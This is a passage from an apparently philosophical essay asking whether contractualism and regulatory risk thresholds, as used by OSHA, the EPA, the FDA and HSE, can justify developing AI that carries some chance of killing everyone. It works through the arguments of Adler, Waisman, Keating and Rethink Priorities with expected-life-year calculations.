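1 − (1 − 1/1,521)⁴⁵ ≈ 2.9%

This risk is 29 times OSHA's benchmark for a significant risk, and more than half of the AI researchers' 5% estimate. Waisman would not require industry to go further than is feasible, because that would disrupt an activity that does more good than harm overall. This is a judgement about total welfare, and Waisman openly combines such judgements with contractualism. A strict contractualist would have to ask whether the disruption would burden anyone more than a 3% chance of fatal cancer burdens a worker.

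Even people with identical prospects may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. One person might accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for a modest benefit and another might refuse it, without either being unreasonable. In *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021), the philosopher Tobey Scharding objects that ex ante contractualists ignore these differences. Scharding proposes permitting only risks that fall within the population's average attitude to risk. This would produce a limit, but the limit would change as attitudes changed. A cautious person could also object to bearing a risk because other people are more willing to take it, and contractualists normally take this kind of objection seriously.

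### Adler's case against a cutoff

In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler asks whether any major moral theory would tell a perfectly rational and conscientious official to treat risks differently above and below some threshold. Adler's definition of a de minimis test is broad enough to cover both an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a level of 1 in a million.

The answer is clearest for officials who want to maximise expected welfare. If *p* is the probability of an accident, they calculate:

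*p* × (welfare if the accident happens) + (1 − *p*) × (welfare if it does not)

As *p* falls, the accident counts for less and less, but it never suddenly stops counting.

A cutoff at one in a million also seems hard to justify with theories of individual rights, though they might seem more promising because it is natural to think that a tiny risk wrongs nobody. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette with another person using a bomb that has a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim, but the cutoff would excuse the act. A ban on everything above one in a million could also rule out ordinary driving.

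Adler thinks it makes more sense to compare each risk with its benefits. He draws on the philosopher David McCarthy, who holds that imposing any risk of death, however small, needs justification. On this view, because killing is worse than failing to save money, the benefits must exceed the value of the expected deaths by some multiple. The table shows Adler's example of a polluter who could use a cleaner but more expensive process, with each death valued at $6 million.

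| Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year | Yearly savings from polluting | Savings ÷ value of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $70 million | 1.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | $70 million | 117 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | $0.7 million | 1.2 |

Adler assumes the required multiple is well above 1.2 but plausibly below 117. The polluter may then impose a one-in-a-million risk to save $70 million, but not to save $0.7 million. In the second case, the pollution is as hard to justify as when the risk was 100 times higher.

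Contractarians, who ask what people would agree to in a hypothetical contract, do not clearly need a cutoff either. If the people making the contract maximise their own expected wellbeing, each does the same calculation as the welfare-maximising official. If they follow John Rawls and use maximin, they judge each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, so they cannot ignore small probabilities.

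Adler explicitly leaves open what altruistic people would agree to if they were choosing general rules. This version of the question is the closest to Scanlon's theory, so *Why De Minimis?* does not refute a contractualist defence of risk limits. Adler doubts that altruism alone would lead to a cutoff, but thinks people might plausibly choose one if their rules had to guide officials with limited time and ability. The reason for the cutoff would then be the officials' limitations.

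The best defence Adler finds for de minimis levels is therefore that they save effort. But nobody has a good method for telling useful shortcuts from harmful ones. Ignoring every risk below 1 in 10 would also save a great deal of work. An official who used the full analysis to check whether a shortcut was worthwhile would lose the time the shortcut was meant to save.

If this is the purpose of the one-in-a-million threshold, exceeding it means only that a risk warrants closer examination. An AI risk 50,000 times higher would clearly warrant it, but the ratio could not show whether the benefits justify the risk.

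### What makes the limits move

The best evidence for step 2 was that regulators care about the most exposed person. Waisman cites Adler's *Against 'Individual Risk'* for the opposing view that only population risk matters morally. In reply, Waisman compares a 50% risk of death for each of two people with a one-in-a-million risk for each of a million people. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. But the two people would be terrified and might give up almost everything they own to escape, while most of the million would hardly care about a risk roughly one-sixth as large as their lifetime risk of being killed by lightning.

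This example supports paying attention to individual risk, but it does not favour contractualism over its rivals. Waisman also cites Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, who thought people were plausibly more than a thousand times as reluctant to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk as a one-in-a-million risk. If so, an agency that only compared costs and benefits would also give extra protection to people who face a high risk.

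A better test is to ask what should change a limit under each explanation. The table shows the answers for a fixed cap on each person's risk, ex ante contractualism, and a comparison of total costs and benefits.

| What might change the limit | Fixed cap | Ex ante contractualism | Total costs and benefits | What agencies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people at risk | No | No | Yes | They often act on smaller individual risks when they expect more deaths |
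| Cost of reducing the risk | No | Yes, depending on how much any one person pays | Yes | Cost often matters, but less when the risk is very high |
| What the industry can afford | No | Only if someone would suffer badly from its closure | Only as part of the total cost | It determines how far OSHA goes |
| Benefit to the person at risk | No | Yes | Yes | They allow a larger risk from medicines than from residues in meat |

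A contractualist has the most trouble explaining why regulators consider the number of people at risk. In the decisions Travis and colleagues studied, agencies tolerated larger individual risks when they expected few deaths, as the EPA did with phosphorus plants. But the most exposed neighbour of such a plant faces the same risk however many other people are in danger.

OSHA's rules do not fully match a contractualist principle either. Keating reports that the agency generally considers a standard affordable if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue. When it considered a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre for electroplating companies, it found that compliance would take 65% of their profits and decided that this could threaten the industry's competitive structure. So workers in a profitable industry can get better protection than workers who breathe the same substance in a struggling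 one. That would be hard to justify to the workers with less protection unless the stricter limit would eliminate their jobs.

Step 1 is most nearly true of the highest limits. The agencies Travis and colleagues studied acted regardless of cost when a risk exceeded their highest threshold, and HSE defends its upper limit in terms of each person's rights. But the FDA chose one in a million because it considered a risk that small insignificant.

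The argument from practice is therefore much stronger if its cap is HSE's upper limit instead of one in a million. But that makes step 3 less certain, because the researchers' 5% exceeds HSE's limit for the public over 70 years and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not.

### Complaints that do not depend on a limit

People might be able to reject the risk from AI even if regulators had chosen all their limits arbitrarily. Contractualists can judge the risk directly, by comparing the complaints of those who would bear it with the complaints of those who would lose out if nobody took it.

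Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* is mainly about charitable giving, but it also applies ex ante contractualism to extinction. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.) In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Someone who can protect either Amy or the 200 should probably protect Amy, although protecting the others would prevent two expected deaths instead of half of one. For similar reasons, the paper concludes that donors should usually protect very poor people from malaria before trying to reduce a small risk of extinction.

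Rethink Priorities concedes that the answer changes if AI is likely enough to kill people now alive and a donor can reduce that risk enough. An AI company's conduct would also be harder to justify than a donor's, because the company creates the danger, while the donor only fails to remove it.

Extinction would also prevent all future generations, but on Rethink Priorities' version of the theory, the case still rests almost entirely on the complaints of people already alive. On this version, a possible future person has a claim only in proportion to their chance of ever existing. If a man produces 2 trillion sperm and a woman has 350,000 eggs, a couple has about 7 × 10¹⁷ possible children, so the chance that any particular one will be born is minute.

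To see how those complaints compare, suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone immediately. A child with 70 years left to live would gain nothing from AI, perhaps because the child's family could never afford the treatments it makes possible. A patient with one year left might gain a cure that adds 20 years. Measured in expected years of life, the child would lose:

0.05 × 70 = 3.5 years

If AI has a 10% chance of producing the cure in time, the patient would gain:

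0.95 × 0.10 × 20 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85 years

The child has the stronger complaint and so could reasonably reject a rule that allows AI to go ahead. If the chance of a cure is 30%, the patient's expected gain rises to 5.65 years, and the patient then has the stronger complaint. The next table gives the chance of a cure at which the two complaints are equal.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Child's expected loss | Chance of a cure that makes the complaints equal |
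|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 39% |
| 5% | 3.5 years | 19% |
| 0.38% | about 3 months | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.6 days | 0.04% |

In these figures, a year of life lost to an imposed danger counts the same as a year gained from a cure. Keating would disagree, because we have stronger duties to avoid harming people than to benefit them. Keating adds in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that severe and irreparable injuries call for greater precautions than injuries that can heal. If an imposed loss counts twice as much as a missed benefit, a 5% risk would require a 37% chance of a cure, rather than 19%, to balance the complaints.

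The example also exposes a weakness in strict ex ante contractualism. If the patient's complaint is even slightly stronger than the child's, it favors the patient, even if billions of other people share the child's complaint. Rethink Priorities describes a more flexible version, in which many people can outweigh one person if their claims are nearly as strong. For example, it would allow someone to save 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying instead of one person who has a 50% chance. Under that version, billions of people who each stood to lose 3.5 years might outweigh a patient who stood to gain 5.65.

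The patient's complaint also depends on there being no safer way to get the cure. If a more limited AI system built for medical research offered the same chance of a cure with much less danger, the patient would lose little under a rule that allowed only the safer system. The child could then reasonably reject the more dangerous one, even if its risk were below every regulatory limit. Just as Adler's polluter could not justify a one-in-a-million risk to save $0.7 million, an AI company could not justify imposing the same risk on everyone to avoid paying for a cheap safety test.
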